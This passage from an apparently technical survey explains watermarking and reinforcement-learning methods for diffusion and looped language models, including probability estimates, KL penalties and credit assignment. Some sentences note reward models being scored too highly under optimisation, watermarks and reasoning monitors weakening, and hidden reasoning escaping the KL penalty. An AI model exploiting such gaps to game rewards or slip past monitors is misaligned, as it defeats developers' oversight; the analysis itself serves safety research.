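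Redrawing can bring back the two-cities problem. Suppose the model wrote "New" when "New" and "Los" were equally likely, then wrote "York" with near certainty. If the sampler redraws both words from the saved probabilities, half the results will be "Los York". On LLaDA 2.1, which can edit its own tokens, a green list tied to positions barely affected code completions when the sampler applied it during generation, with similarity to the correct code at 40.9, compared with 40.5 without a watermark. When the sampler applied the list only after the block was finished, similarity fell to 31.3, while detection at a 5% false-positive rate rose from 85.6% to 93.6%.

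TIDEmark, Luxembourg and colleagues' method, chooses the tokens in a block jointly and scores them in pairs. At a strong setting, similarity stayed at 37.3 and detection was 92.6%. DiffusionGemma also revises its tokens, so it is a good candidate for this approach. The provider would watermark each finished canvas before showing it to the user or starting the next one.

### Looped models

Ouro and Huginn don't need these repairs, because they always have the preceding token before they choose the next one. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* describes applying that watermark with a logits processor, which adjusts the model's output scores before the sampler draws a token. This step can be applied whether the scores come from one pass through the layers or four. Detection doesn't use the model, so changing the number of loops between writing and checking doesn't affect it, though it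 would affect detectors based on token probabilities. If extra loops make a model more certain of its next token, the watermark will be weaker, as it is in code, and the provider may need a larger $\delta$ or a longer text. In a continuous-thought model, the watermark covers only the written tokens.

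## Response probabilities in preference and reinforcement learning

Watermarks and detectors use a model's token probabilities without changing the model, while reinforcement learning from human feedback uses them to train it. Developers reward responses that people like, and training raises the probability of those responses and lowers the probability of others. Developers can compute a response's exact probability with a left-to-right model but not with a diffusion model.

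### Where training needs the probability

Developers start by showing people two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better. They then train a reward model $r$ to predict the choices. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, give the standard loss, which for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ is

$$-\log\sigma\left(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\right).$$

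The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If the reward model scores one response 2 points above the other, it predicts that people would prefer the higher-scoring one 88% of the time.

The reward model takes only finished text as input, so scoring works however the text was generated. A reward model built for Gemma 4 could score DiffusionGemma's responses without modification, though its scores might be less accurate for responses containing errors that left-to-right models rarely make.

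The difficulty begins when developers use the rewards to update the model, which researchers call the policy. The basic method, the policy gradient, changes the model's weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The advantage $A$ is the response's reward minus what the model was expected to get. If four responses to a prompt earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the advantages are 0.75 and three times −0.25. Training raises the probability of the first response and lowers the others.

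Generating responses is slow, so PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) use each batch for several updates. After the first update, the model is no longer the one that wrote the responses. Both methods correct for this with a ratio of new to old probability at each token:

$$\rho_k=\frac{\pi_\theta(y^k\mid x,y^{<k})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^k\mid x,y^{<k})}.$$

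PPO and GRPO maximise the smaller of $\rho_k A$ and $\mathrm{clip}(\rho_k,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A$. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the probability of a token in a good response has risen from 0.20 to 0.30. The ratio is 1.5, above the limit of 1.2, so the token adds nothing more to the update. PPO trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt.

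Developers often also subtract a KL penalty from the reward:

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right].$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model as it was before this training. The penalty has a safety purpose, because a reward model only approximates human judgement, and training hard against it tends to produce responses that it scores too highly. The penalty discourages large departures from the reference model, whose behaviour is already known, and helps preserve earlier safety training.

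Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the preference pairs themselves:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

| Part of training | Probabilities it needs |
|---|---|
| Reward model | None from the policy |
| Policy gradient | The whole response, under the current model |
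| PPO and GRPO ratio | Each token, under the current and old models |
| KL penalty | The whole response, under the current and reference models |
| DPO | Two whole responses, each under the current and reference models |

A left-to-right model computes all of these probabilities in one pass per response, repeated for each model involved. *Inpainting-Guided Policy Optimization for Diffusion Large Language Models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the chain rule also splits the KL penalty into a sum over tokens.

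### A sum over every order

A masked diffusion model can arrive at the same response by many paths. If $z$ is a path from a fully masked canvas to the finished text $y$, then

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{z\,\text{ending in}\,y}\pi_\theta(z\mid x).$$

During training, the sampler draws tokens at random so that the responses differ, and it ranks positions by the probability of the drawn tokens. A different draw can therefore lead to a different order, so this sum still includes more than one path even when the sampler keeps its most confident predictions.

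The ratio in PPO and GRPO uses the probability of each token given the tokens before it, such as the tenth given the first nine, but a diffusion model may have written the tenth token first. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes such probabilities as ill-defined or hard to compute for these models.

### Estimates from masked text

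One group of fixes masks some or all of the finished response and estimates its probability from the model's predictions. *SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad et al., 2025) describes the main versions.

d1 uses GRPO with the cheapest estimate. It masks the entire response, runs the network once, and reads off the probability of each token. It also masks a few tokens of the prompt at random. In the two-city example, this gives "New York" a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/2. It also gives 1/4 to "New Angeles", which a sampler that fills one position at a time would never write. d1's estimate can therefore be too low or too high, so it isn't a bound at all.

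wd1 keeps this estimate but rearranges the objective. It builds the old and reference models into the weights on the sampled responses, so it has to estimate only the current model's probability. An error in that estimate still matters, but the method no longer divides one bad estimate by another.

LLaDA 1.5 is LLaDA trained with DPO on 350,000 preference pairs. Its developers replaced each of the four log-probabilities in the DPO loss with the ELBO, the lower bound used in pretraining. Each ELBO estimate varies with which tokens are masked, so their method, variance-reduced preference optimisation, divides a fixed number of network passes to minimise this variation.

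Noise affects DPO updates even if it averages to zero. The size of each update is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the argument of the sigmoid in the loss, including $\beta$. If the model already prefers the right response with $m=2$, this factor is 0.12. If noise makes $m$ appear to be 0 half the time and 4 the other half, the factor averages 0.26, which makes the average update more than twice as large for a pair the model has already learned.

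Ou and colleagues also use the ELBO, but they treat the whole response as one action instead of splitting the bound into tokens. Small differences per token can add up to a very large whole-response ratio. If the new model's bound is higher by 0.05 per token, the ratio for a 256-token response is $e^{12.8}$, or about 360,000. Dividing the total difference by the length first gives $e^{0.05}\approx1.05$. On Sudoku, using the ELBO with whole-response actions was the only one of four combinations that learned steadily. Training collapsed when the ELBO was split into tokens, and neither version with a one-pass estimate learned effectively.

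These estimates also use the wrong context. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) argues that neither a fully masked response nor a randomly masked one resembles the drafts the model had as input while generating, and that this mismatch makes policy gradients unreliable. Wang and colleagues reduce the mismatch by masking in blocks, as LLaDA's sampler does. They mask random tokens in one block, leave earlier blocks visible and mask later ones completely. In one version of their method, this raised accuracy on Countdown, a number puzzle, from 45.4% to 69.3%, but made no difference on competition maths.

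### Pushing down a lower bound

Training on a lower bound of a response's probability is a sound way to make good responses more likely but a poor way to make bad ones less likely. Raising the bound raises the minimum value the true probability can take, but when the bound is lowered, the true probability can stay well above it.

Take a two-word response that the sampler can write in either order, choosing the order at random. Its true probability is the average of the probabilities for the two orders. The ELBO averages their *logarithms*, which corresponds to the geometric mean. Suppose both orders start at 0.4, and training cuts one to 0.0001 but leaves the other alone:

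| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability when the left word comes first | 0.4 | 0.0001 |
| Probability when the right word comes first | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Probability implied by the ELBO | 0.4 | 0.006 |
| True probability | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The bound has fallen by a factor of 63, but the model still generates the response half as often as before. If the response were harmful, someone looking only at the training loss would think it had nearly disappeared. A sampler that always used the second order would generate it as often as before.

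Wang and colleagues' method, SPG (sandwiched policy gradient), therefore uses the lower bound for responses with positive advantages and an upper bound for those with negative ones. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect training, the upper bound is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\,\mathbb{E}_{t,z_t}\left[w(t)\,\mathbb{1}(z_t^i=\text{M})\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}(y^i\mid z_t,x)\right].$$

Here $z_t$ is the response masked at noise level $t$, M is the mask, $w(t)$ is the weight from the pretraining loss, and $\beta\ge1$ is a setting unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The logarithm is now outside the average, so the contexts where the model gives a token the highest probability dominate the average. Training against a bad response therefore acts most strongly on the contexts where the model is still likely to produce its tokens, whereas training with the ELBO acts most strongly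 on those where the tokens are already unlikely.

An upper bound that starts far above the true probability can fall a long way before it forces that probability down. Estimates of the bound from a few masks are also biased, so SPG's best version uses an equal mixture of the upper and lower bounds for penalised responses.

Penalising bad responses improved SPG's scores more than adding the upper bound did. SPG scored 68.8% on Sudoku when trained without negative examples. Penalising bad responses with the lower bound raised this to 82.4%, and using a mixture of the two bounds raised it to 90.0%. The corresponding scores on grade-school maths were 77.4%, 80.9% and 83.1%.

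### Scoring the path

The other family of repairs avoids the sum over paths. Every path ends in exactly one response, so the average reward over paths equals the average reward over responses. A developer can therefore record the path the sampler took and reward or penalise that path. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its denoising steps, which the model can calculate.

Calculating it for every step takes a lot of compute. When Wang and colleagues tried one such method on eight A100 chips, each update took 7.5 minutes, compared with 0.6 for SPG. StepMerge reduces the work by grouping neighbouring steps and treating all tokens filled within a group as if they were filled at the same time.

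In each step, the sampler draws a token for every masked position, then chooses which positions to keep. Raajesh, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models*, argue that StepMerge leaves out this choice. The choice depends on the model's confidence, so it is part of the model's behaviour and training should adjust it too.

Ordinarily, the sampler keeps the most confident positions by a fixed rule, which gives no gradient. Raajesh and colleagues make the choice random. Position $i$, whose drawn token has probability $p_i$, has a chance of selection proportional to $p_i^{1/\tau}$, and their setting of $\tau=0.5$ squares the probabilities. If two positions have tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the sampler picks the first with a chance of 0.81/(0.81 + 0.36), or 69%. The policy gradient then has two terms for every step:

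$$\mathbb{E}\left[R\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\text{tokens}_t)+\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\text{positions}_t)\right)\right],$$

where $R$ is the reward for the finished response. The position term uses predictions that the model has already made, so it needs no extra passes.

Suppose a model solves a problem correctly when it fills in the calculation before the answer, and fails when it fills in the answer first. The token term changes which words the model predicts in each situation. The position term can also make the model more likely to fill in the calculation first. This might reduce the answer-first responses that make LLaDA's reasoning hard to interpret, but Raajesh and colleagues report accuracy, not the order in which the model filled in answers and reasoning.

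Adding the position term to StepMerge raised LLaDA's score from 83.3% to 85.9% on grade-school maths, from 39.1% to 42.2% on competition maths, and by about three points on each of two coding tests. The comparison is clean because both versions used the same code and differed only in that term.

### Results on the same base model

The table gives accuracy for LLaDA-8B-Instruct after each kind of training, with 256-token responses. Wang and colleagues measured the first five rows, and the last row combines results from two parts of Raajesh and colleagues' paper.

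| Training | How it estimates probability | Grade-school maths | Competition maths | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.2 | 32.4 | 16.8 | 27.7 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | ELBO | 80.5 | 32.2 | 21.1 | 26.9 |
| d1 | One pass, all masked | 80.6 | 36.0 | 30.9 | 32.5 |
| wd1 | One pass, all masked | 81.5 | 37.4 | 52.3 | 32.1 |
| SPG | Lower and upper bounds | 86.1 | 40.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |
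| Mask-Aware Policy Gradients | Path, including positions | 85.9 | 42.2 | 71.4 | 94.9 |

Methods with better estimates scored higher, especially on the puzzles. But the top two methods are close, and their ranking on grade-school maths depends on who ran SPG, since Raajesh and colleagues got 83.9% from its public code instead of 86.1%. Wang and colleagues chose each model's best checkpoint by its accuracy on the test questions, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic. LLaDA 1.5 isn't directly comparable, because its developers trained it on general preferences, while the others were trained on these kinds of problems.

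What a model learns in this training also depends on the sampler. All the models used blocks of 32 tokens during training. When Raajesh and colleagues let their trained model fill the whole response in any order, its grade-school maths score fell from 85.9% to 63.1%. The untrained model's score fell from 77.2% to 23.9%. A developer who trains for safety with one decoding schedule should therefore test with the schedule users will get.

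### DiffusionGemma's reinforcement learning

DiffusionGemma's developers used reinforcement learning to improve quality and speed at the same time. After the model had learned to denoise text, it still needed many passes to write well. When limited to 48 passes, it often began reasoning sensibly and then repeated the same tokens.

In the final training stage, the model generates responses using many passes, and a joint objective both raises their reward and trains the model to reach the same quality in fewer passes. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, this improved the average score on graduate-level science and coding by 10 points and raised the number of tokens per pass from 5 to nearly 20. The rewards covered helpfulness and instruction-following as well as maths and code, which makes this a rare case of a large diffusion model trained partly for general helpfulness.

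Generation is faster because training lowers the entropy of the model's predictions, so the sampler can stop sooner. Lower entropy could weaken other safety methods. A watermark has less room to change a nearly certain word, and a detector that relies on the model's uncertainty has less signal. Responses also became nearly half as long, whereas training usually makes the responses of left-to-right reasoning models longer. Shorter reasoning generally gives a monitor less text to check.

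The report's description of this stage doesn't include a formula for the loss or mention a KL penalty. Readers therefore can't tell from it how a developer should estimate response probabilities, or how far the rewards moved the model from its starting point.

### What estimation error does to the KL penalty

An error in the policy gradient mostly makes training less effective, and developers will notice if the reward stops rising. An error in the KL penalty is harder to notice because the reward can keep rising while the model drifts from the reference model.

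Let $B$ be the ELBO of a response and $g$ the gap between the ELBO and the true log-probability. Then

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)=(B_\theta-B_{\text{ref}})+(g_\theta-g_{\text{ref}}).$$

A penalty based on the ELBO includes only the first bracket. It is accurate if the gap stays the same during training, but nothing guarantees this.

Suppose the reference model gives a two-word response a probability of 0.2 in each of its two possible generation orders, and training changes these to 0.8 and 0.05. The geometric mean is still 0.2, so the ELBO is unchanged and this response adds nothing to the estimated penalty. But its true probability has more than doubled, from 0.2 to 0.425, and a sampler that always used the first order would generate it four times as often as before. If the reward model overrates this response, the penalty does not limit the increase.

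The ELBO can also greatly exaggerate how far the model has moved, as in the earlier example where one order fell from 0.4 to 0.0001. The penalty would then discourage a change that the developer wants.

d1's one-pass estimate can miss even larger changes. Imagine one model that writes only "New York" and "Los Angeles", and another that writes only "New Angeles" and "Los York". On a fully masked canvas, both give each word a probability of 1/2. The estimated KL divergence is zero, although the two models never write the same thing.

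Noise creates a separate problem, which depends on the formula for the penalty. If $D$ is the estimated difference in log-probability between the current and reference models, three common formulas are

$$k_1=D,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12D^2,\qquad k_3=e^{-D}-1+D.$$

Suppose the two models agree about a 256-token response, but noise makes $D$ either 6 or −6, an error of only 0.02 per token. The average is then 0 for $k_1$, 18 for $k_2$, and about 200 for $k_3$, whose formula contains an exponential. In Ou and colleagues' Sudoku experiment, training collapsed with $k_1$, stalled at a low reward with $k_3$, and worked well with $k_2$. But they judged the formulas by reward, so the experiment shows which penalty allows the model to learn, not which one best keeps it near its starting point.

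Even exact probabilities don't guarantee a correct penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows for language models in general that an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence can still produce biased gradients, depending on how the developer uses it. Ou and colleagues chose $k_2$ partly because it gives the right gradient, but that guarantee assumes true log-probabilities, so it no longer holds when the ELBO replaces them.

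Several methods omit the KL penalty. Raajesh and colleagues rely on clipping to keep each update small, but small changes can still add up over 8,000 steps. SPG also omits the penalty, and Wang and colleagues list the correct use of KL penalties in diffusion models as an open problem. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts a method that learns from single responses marked good or bad. The original method compares each response with a KL term for its prompt. The paper describes that term as intractable and replaces it with one number shared across the batch.

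Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GDSD*, keep the restraint but avoid the response probability. Reinforcement learning with KL penalties has a known best solution:

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y)^{1-\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta}\,e^{\psi A(y)}.$$

The method turns this into a target for the model's predictions at masked positions. The target blends the old and reference models' predictions and adds a bonus or penalty of strength $\psi$ based on the advantage. This pulls each prediction toward the reference model's without requiring a ratio estimate. Accuracy rose by up to 19.6% over earlier ELBO-based methods on planning puzzles with Dream, and by 0.6% to 5% on LLaDA's tasks. However, the constraint applies to randomly masked text, so it still doesn't directly limit changes in the deployed sampler's output.

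Path-based methods offer a more conservative penalty. The KL divergence between two models' paths is never smaller than the divergence between their responses, because each path includes the response, so limiting the path divergence also limits the response divergence. This requires choosing positions at random, as Raajesh and colleagues do, because under a fixed rule one model may take paths that are impossible for the other. StepMerge would make the guarantee approximate.

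Researchers could measure the error directly on short responses. A ten-token response has only 1,024 partly masked versions, and for a sampler that fills one random position at a time, running the network on each version is enough to compute the response's exact probability. Comparing the exact KL divergence with each estimate throughout training would show whether the penalty fails in practice or only in constructed examples.

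### Little evidence about preferences or harm

Most of these results come from maths, code and puzzles, where a program can check the answer. Such a checker is much harder to fool than a model of human preferences, so dropping the KL penalty is less risky. Success without the penalty on Sudoku is therefore weak evidence that training on human preferences would also work without it. A high maths score also doesn't show whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

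The little evidence about harm is mixed. In Jeung and colleagues' tests of A2D, LLaDA 1.5 was almost as vulnerable to attack as the original LLaDA, which isn't surprising because LLaDA 1.5's preference training was general-purpose. Preference optimisation for safety then protected LLaDA much better than it protected LLaDA 1.5. Preference training can therefore make a diffusion model safer even with estimated probabilities, though not reliably. The tests don't show how much of the difference comes from estimation error, because there is no exact version to compare against.

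DiffusionGemma might allow a closer test. A developer could train two copies on the same safety preferences, one using exact probabilities in left-to-right mode and the other using estimated ones in diffusion mode. Measuring refusals and jailbreaks for each copy in both modes would show whether the estimates weaken safety training and whether training in one mode carries over to the other.

### Looped models

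Looped models such as Ouro need none of these repairs because they compute exact next-token probabilities, which PPO, GRPO, DPO and the KL penalty can all use. The model should run the same number of loops when it generates a response and when it scores that response in training. Otherwise, the probability ratio will differ from 1 before any update.

A continuous-thought model such as Coconut computes its reasoning vectors deterministically from the prompt, so the written answer still has an exact probability. The KL penalty covers only the written answer. Training could therefore change the hidden reasoning completely without any penalty, as long as the probabilities of the written answers stayed the same.

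## Assigning credit to tokens and denoising steps

Reinforcement learning usually gives one reward for a whole response, so even a developer who knows the response's exact probability still has to work out which choices in it earned that reward. GRPO gives every token the same advantage instead of distinguishing between them. If a 200-token solution goes wrong in its last line, training makes all 200 tokens less likely, including the correct ones.

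### Credit from left to right

Left-to-right generation gives this problem a simple structure, which Kunde, Doudi and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages*, describe as a decision process over tokens. The state is the prompt and the response so far, the action is the next token, and the reward arrives at the end. A value function $V$ estimates the expected final reward from each state. Ma and colleagues give the standard way to turn these values into an advantage for each action:

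$$\delta_k=r_k+\gamma V(s_{k+1})-V(s_k),\qquad A_k=\delta_k+\gamma\lambda A_{k+1}.$$

Here $s_k$ is the state before action $k$, $r_k$ is any reward received at that point, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\lambda$ sets how much later changes in value count towards earlier actions.

Suppose a model solves a maths problem in three steps. It sets up the right equation, simplifies it correctly and then makes an arithmetic slip, so the reward is 0 instead of 1. If the model started again from the prompt, it would succeed in 4 of 8 attempts. It would succeed in 6 of 8 if it continued from the end of the first step, and in 7 of 8 from the end of the second. With $\gamma=1$, the credit is:

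| Step | Value before | Value after | Advantage, $\lambda=0$ | Advantage, $\lambda=1$ | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the equation (correct) | 0.5 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Simplify it (correct) | 0.75 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| Calculate the answer (wrong) | 0.875 | 0 | −0.875 | −0.875 | −0.5 |

Only the change in value, in the $\lambda=0$ column, rewards the two correct steps. Uniform credit still works on average, because a correct set-up appears in more successes than failures, so its credit is positive over many responses. Kunde and colleagues prove the equivalent result for diffusion models. Finer credit therefore helps mainly by reducing noise, which lets the model learn more from the same number of responses.

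A process reward model instead scores each reasoning step in order, so it might give the three steps 1, 1 and 0. Karimi Monsefi, Culver and colleagues (2026) point out in *DACA-GRPO* that this requires training another model or collecting extra annotations. But a process reward model can give an unsound step a low score even when the final answer is right, which a value function based only on the final answer can't do.

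A third option is to return to an earlier point and write new endings. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) let the model choose the restart point and report better results than with GRPO or random restart points. Restarting is easy in a left-to-right model because every prefix is a state the model passed through.

### Actions on a canvas

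In a masked diffusion model, the state is a partly filled sequence, and the action is the set of tokens the sampler fills in during one pass. Credit can therefore go to passes, positions or both. If one pass writes the equals sign in the first step of a solution and the wrong digit in the third, assigning credit to the pass as a whole penalises both tokens. Penalising only the digit requires a further signal.

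A process reward model can still score a finished solution from top to bottom, but the language model may not have generated it in that order. If the sampler filled in the answer before the set-up, a correct set-up would get credit for an answer it didn't help produce.

### Weighting tokens by influence

DACA-GRPO uses predictions that a diffusion model normally discards, namely those for positions that the sampler leaves masked. Karimi Monsefi and colleagues measure how much the newly filled tokens raise the model's confidence in the rest of its own final text:

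$$\delta_k=\frac{1}{|M_{k+1}|}\sum_{i\in M_{k+1}}\left[\log p_\theta(x^i\mid z_{k+1})-\log p_\theta(x^i\mid z_k)\right].$$

Here $z_k$ and $z_{k+1}$ are the canvas before and after the new tokens, $M_{k+1}$ is the set of positions still masked afterwards, and $x^i$ is the token that eventually fills position $i$. The method compares $\delta_k$ across several responses to the same prompt. Tokens from a pass that scores 1.5 standard deviations above average get a weight of 1.15, so an advantage of −0.5 becomes −0.575. The weights stay between 0.79 and 1.21, and recording them adds at most 3.2% to training time.

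This signal measures influence, not correctness. In the three-step example, a correct set-up might make the rest of the failed solution much easier to predict, in which case DACA-GRPO would penalise it more than an unimportant word, whereas credit based on the change in value would reward it.

*DTCA* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, October 2026), the newest of these methods, has the same limitation. Before training, it fills in tokens one at a time, measures how much each raises the model's confidence at the remaining masks, and averages the results by part of speech. Verbs raised confidence the most, while prepositions and determiners such as "the" raised it less. Each category gets a fixed weight between 0.8 and 1.2. If a pass has an advantage of 0.5 and fills in one token with a weight of 1.2 and another with a weight of 0.8, the tokens receive advantages of 0.6 and 0.4. The same weights help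 select which passes to train on. A separate correction balances updates that raise the entropy of predictions against those that lower it.

With 256-token responses, DTCA raised LLaDA's score from 36.4% to 43.2% on competition maths and from 83.2% to 85.3% on grade-school maths. The earlier method it builds on, reinforcement learning from denoising feedback, reached 41.2% and 83.4%.

### An advantage for every pass

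Kunde and colleagues' EGSPO-SA gives each denoising pass its own advantage. Because training on every pass would take too much computation, it trains only on the few, such as eight, where the model's predictions have the highest entropy. Kunde and colleagues prove that the error from skipping the others is at most proportional to their total entropy. The selected passes are spread across generation, with slightly more in the middle.

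The advantage also needs a value for each unfinished canvas. Training can fill all the gaps with the model's most likely tokens and score the result. If $\hat x_0$ is this quick completion and $x_0$ is the response that the model eventually wrote, the advantage is

$$A=r(x_0)-r(\hat x_0).$$

Suppose the quick completion of a Sudoku puzzle gets 60% of the empty cells right and the finished response gets 90%. The advantage is 0.3, so the remaining passes were worth running. A left-to-right model has no equivalent shortcut because it predicts only one token ahead.

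The shortcut is less reliable for a maths solution, whose answer may depend on reasoning that the model hasn't written yet. Adding these advantages raised LLaDA's best score from 82.4% to 85.2% on Countdown and from 39.0% to 41.6% on competition maths, but lowered it from 86.1% to 85.0% on grade-school maths. On Dream, adding them raised the score on grade-school maths and lowered it on competition maths.

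### Whether free ordering skips the hard tokens

Finer credit is useful only if training explores different choices at the important points. *The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that free ordering lets diffusion models avoid this exploration. Words such as "Therefore" and "Since" can determine where an argument goes, and models are often uncertain about them. A left-to-right model has to choose such a word when it reaches that position. LLaDA's usual sampler fills in easier words first, and by the time it fills in the connective, the surrounding text may leave only one that fits. Ni and colleagues found that entropy at these words was much lower under free ordering than under left-to-right ordering, although average entropy across all tokens was similar.

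Their main evidence uses Pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in $k$ attempts, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that the model sometimes finds. Free ordering often matched or beat left-to-right ordering on a single attempt but improved less with more attempts. With 1,024 attempts at each HumanEval programming problem, LLaDA solved 21.3% only from left to right and 0.6% only in free order. Pass@k also fell as the blocks got longer and gave the sampler more freedom.

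Ni and colleagues therefore train LLaDA as if it were a left-to-right model. Their method, JustGRPO, gives the network the tokens so far followed by masks and uses only its prediction for the next position. This provides exact token probabilities but requires a separate pass for each token. LLaDA reached 89.1% on grade-school maths and 45.1% on competition maths, compared with 86.9% and 41.8% for SPG when they reran it with matching settings. The trained model could still fill several positions per pass.

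Jeon, Jeon and colleagues replied in *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (September 2026) that most of the lost variety comes from one sampling rule, low-confidence remasking. The rule draws a token for every masked position and keeps the one with the highest probability, so an unlikely token survives only if no other position has drawn a likelier one. Suppose the most likely token at each of ten masked positions has a probability of 0.7. According to the model's probabilities, a position should get a different token 30% of the time. But the rule keeps a different token only if all ten positions draw one, which happens with probability $0.3^{10}$, or about six times in a million.

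A small change to the sampler brought Pass@k close to the left-to-right level. The changed sampler picks the position where the model is most confident, draws one token there, and keeps it whatever it is. On grade-school maths at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, LLaDA kept a token other than the most likely one 37.6% of the time with this rule and 0.7% with the usual rule.

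This is strong evidence against Ni and colleagues' explanation, because the new rule still postpones uncertain positions. It can also explain why longer blocks did worse, since they put more positions in competition. Free ordering can also help exploration. When Jeon and colleagues started each response at the *most* uncertain position and then used the new rule, training improved on left-to-right sampling in all 12 combinations of method and test, by 0.6 to 3.6 points. But their training budget was limited. JustGRPO with left-to-right sampling reached only 81.1% on grade-school maths in their tests, far below the original 89.1%, so the advantage might not last through a full training run.

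### Branches from shared states

*FORKGRPO* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps JustGRPO's left-to-right training and adds credit assignment like that in the three-step example. LLaDA generates eight responses to a prompt, and the first becomes the reference. The method picks three points in the first half of the reference where the next token is most uncertain, preferably just after the end of a sentence or line. LLaDA then generates eight new endings from each point. The average reward of these endings estimates the point's value, and the change in value from one point to the next is the credit for the text between them.

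Averages over eight endings are noisy, so ForkGRPO shrinks small changes. With rewards of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the credit for every segment but the last is

$$\frac{(\Delta V)^3}{(\Delta V)^2+0.25}.$$

A change of 0.5 becomes 0.25, and a change of 1 becomes 0.8. Training also compares the eight endings from each point with one another.

These branches show how often uniform credit rewards or penalizes the wrong segments. Early in training, between about 8% and 38% of the segments in failed responses had raised the estimated chance of success, depending on their position. In successful responses, about 1% to 5% of segments had lowered it. Some of these are sampling errors, since estimates from eight endings agreed with estimates from 32 about the direction of a change 92.3% of the time.

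ForkGRPO beat JustGRPO by 0.4 to 1.2 points on four maths and coding tests. On grade-school maths, it also generated at least 18.75% fewer tokens during training.

### Better credit or better probabilities

The fairest test of finer credit compares two versions of a method that use the same probability estimates. The table gives accuracy with 256-token responses, without and with the finer credit:

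| Method | Grade-school maths | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|
| DACA-GRPO's weights, average over three base methods | 80.1 → 81.0 | 36.9 → 38.8 |
| EGSPO-SA | 86.0 → 84.6 | 37.8 → 40.4 |
| ForkGRPO | 89.7 → 90.3 | Not tested |
| DTCA | 82.9 → 85.3 | 39.4 → 43.2 |

The ForkGRPO comparison is the best controlled, because every version uses exact probabilities and the same branches. Its scores are averages over five runs, though each run lasted only ten updates from an already trained model. DTCA's gains look larger, but its version with uniform credit did worse than the older method it builds on. Some of those gains may therefore come from variation between runs or from how its parts interact.

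DACA-GRPO also includes a better probability estimate, which Karimi Monsefi and colleagues tested separately. The estimate masks a quarter of the response at a time, so the model predicts each token with the other three quarters visible. It then averages these log-probabilities with those from a fully masked response. In the two-city example, masking one word at a time gives "New York" a probability of 1, and masking both words at once gives 1/4. Averaging the logarithms happens to give the correct probability of 1/2.

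On maths, the credit weights alone added 1.4 points on average and the better estimate alone added 1.6. On code, the gains were 2.0 and 3.5 points. The difference was largest when the model had to write strict JSON, where the credit weights added 3.0 points and the better estimate added 12.0. Combining the two usually worked best, with gains of up to 4.8 points on maths, 7.4 on code and 14.1 on JSON. These figures slightly overstate the gains because they use the best of several settings. For wd1 on competition maths with 512 tokens, the credit weights added 1.3 points with the best recording interval but only 0.6 on average.

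Sudoku seems to be the exception. DACA-GRPO's weights raised wd1's accuracy from 40.5% to 76.1% without changing its probability estimates. But Kunde and colleagues quote a published score of 76.4% for ordinary wd1, so the weights may mainly have made up for a weak rerun of the baseline.

Kunde and colleagues' results also suggest that probability estimates matter more than finer credit. EGSPO, the version of their method without separate advantages, gives the same reward to every pass it trains on, so finer credit can't explain why it scored 93.6% on Sudoku while d1 scored 22.1%. Adding separate advantages raised the score by only 0.7 points. EGSPO takes token probabilities from canvases that the sampler produced, while d1 takes them from a fully masked response, though the two methods differ in other ways too.

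For a developer with limited time, the probability estimates are therefore the first thing to improve. Assigning credit more finely adds a smaller gain, at least on problems where a program can check the answer.

### Rewarding hidden steps

Looped models can use any of the left-to-right methods to assign credit to written tokens, but it is harder to assign credit to the loops that run before each token. Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, report that earlier attempts to improve looped models with reinforcement learning failed, and they attribute this to GRPO giving credit only to the last hidden state. Gradients from that state can still reach earlier loops, but those loops get no direct signal. Their method, RLTT, spreads the reward over the hidden states from all the loops. It adds very little computation, and training with it on maths alone also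 improved reasoning on other subjects.

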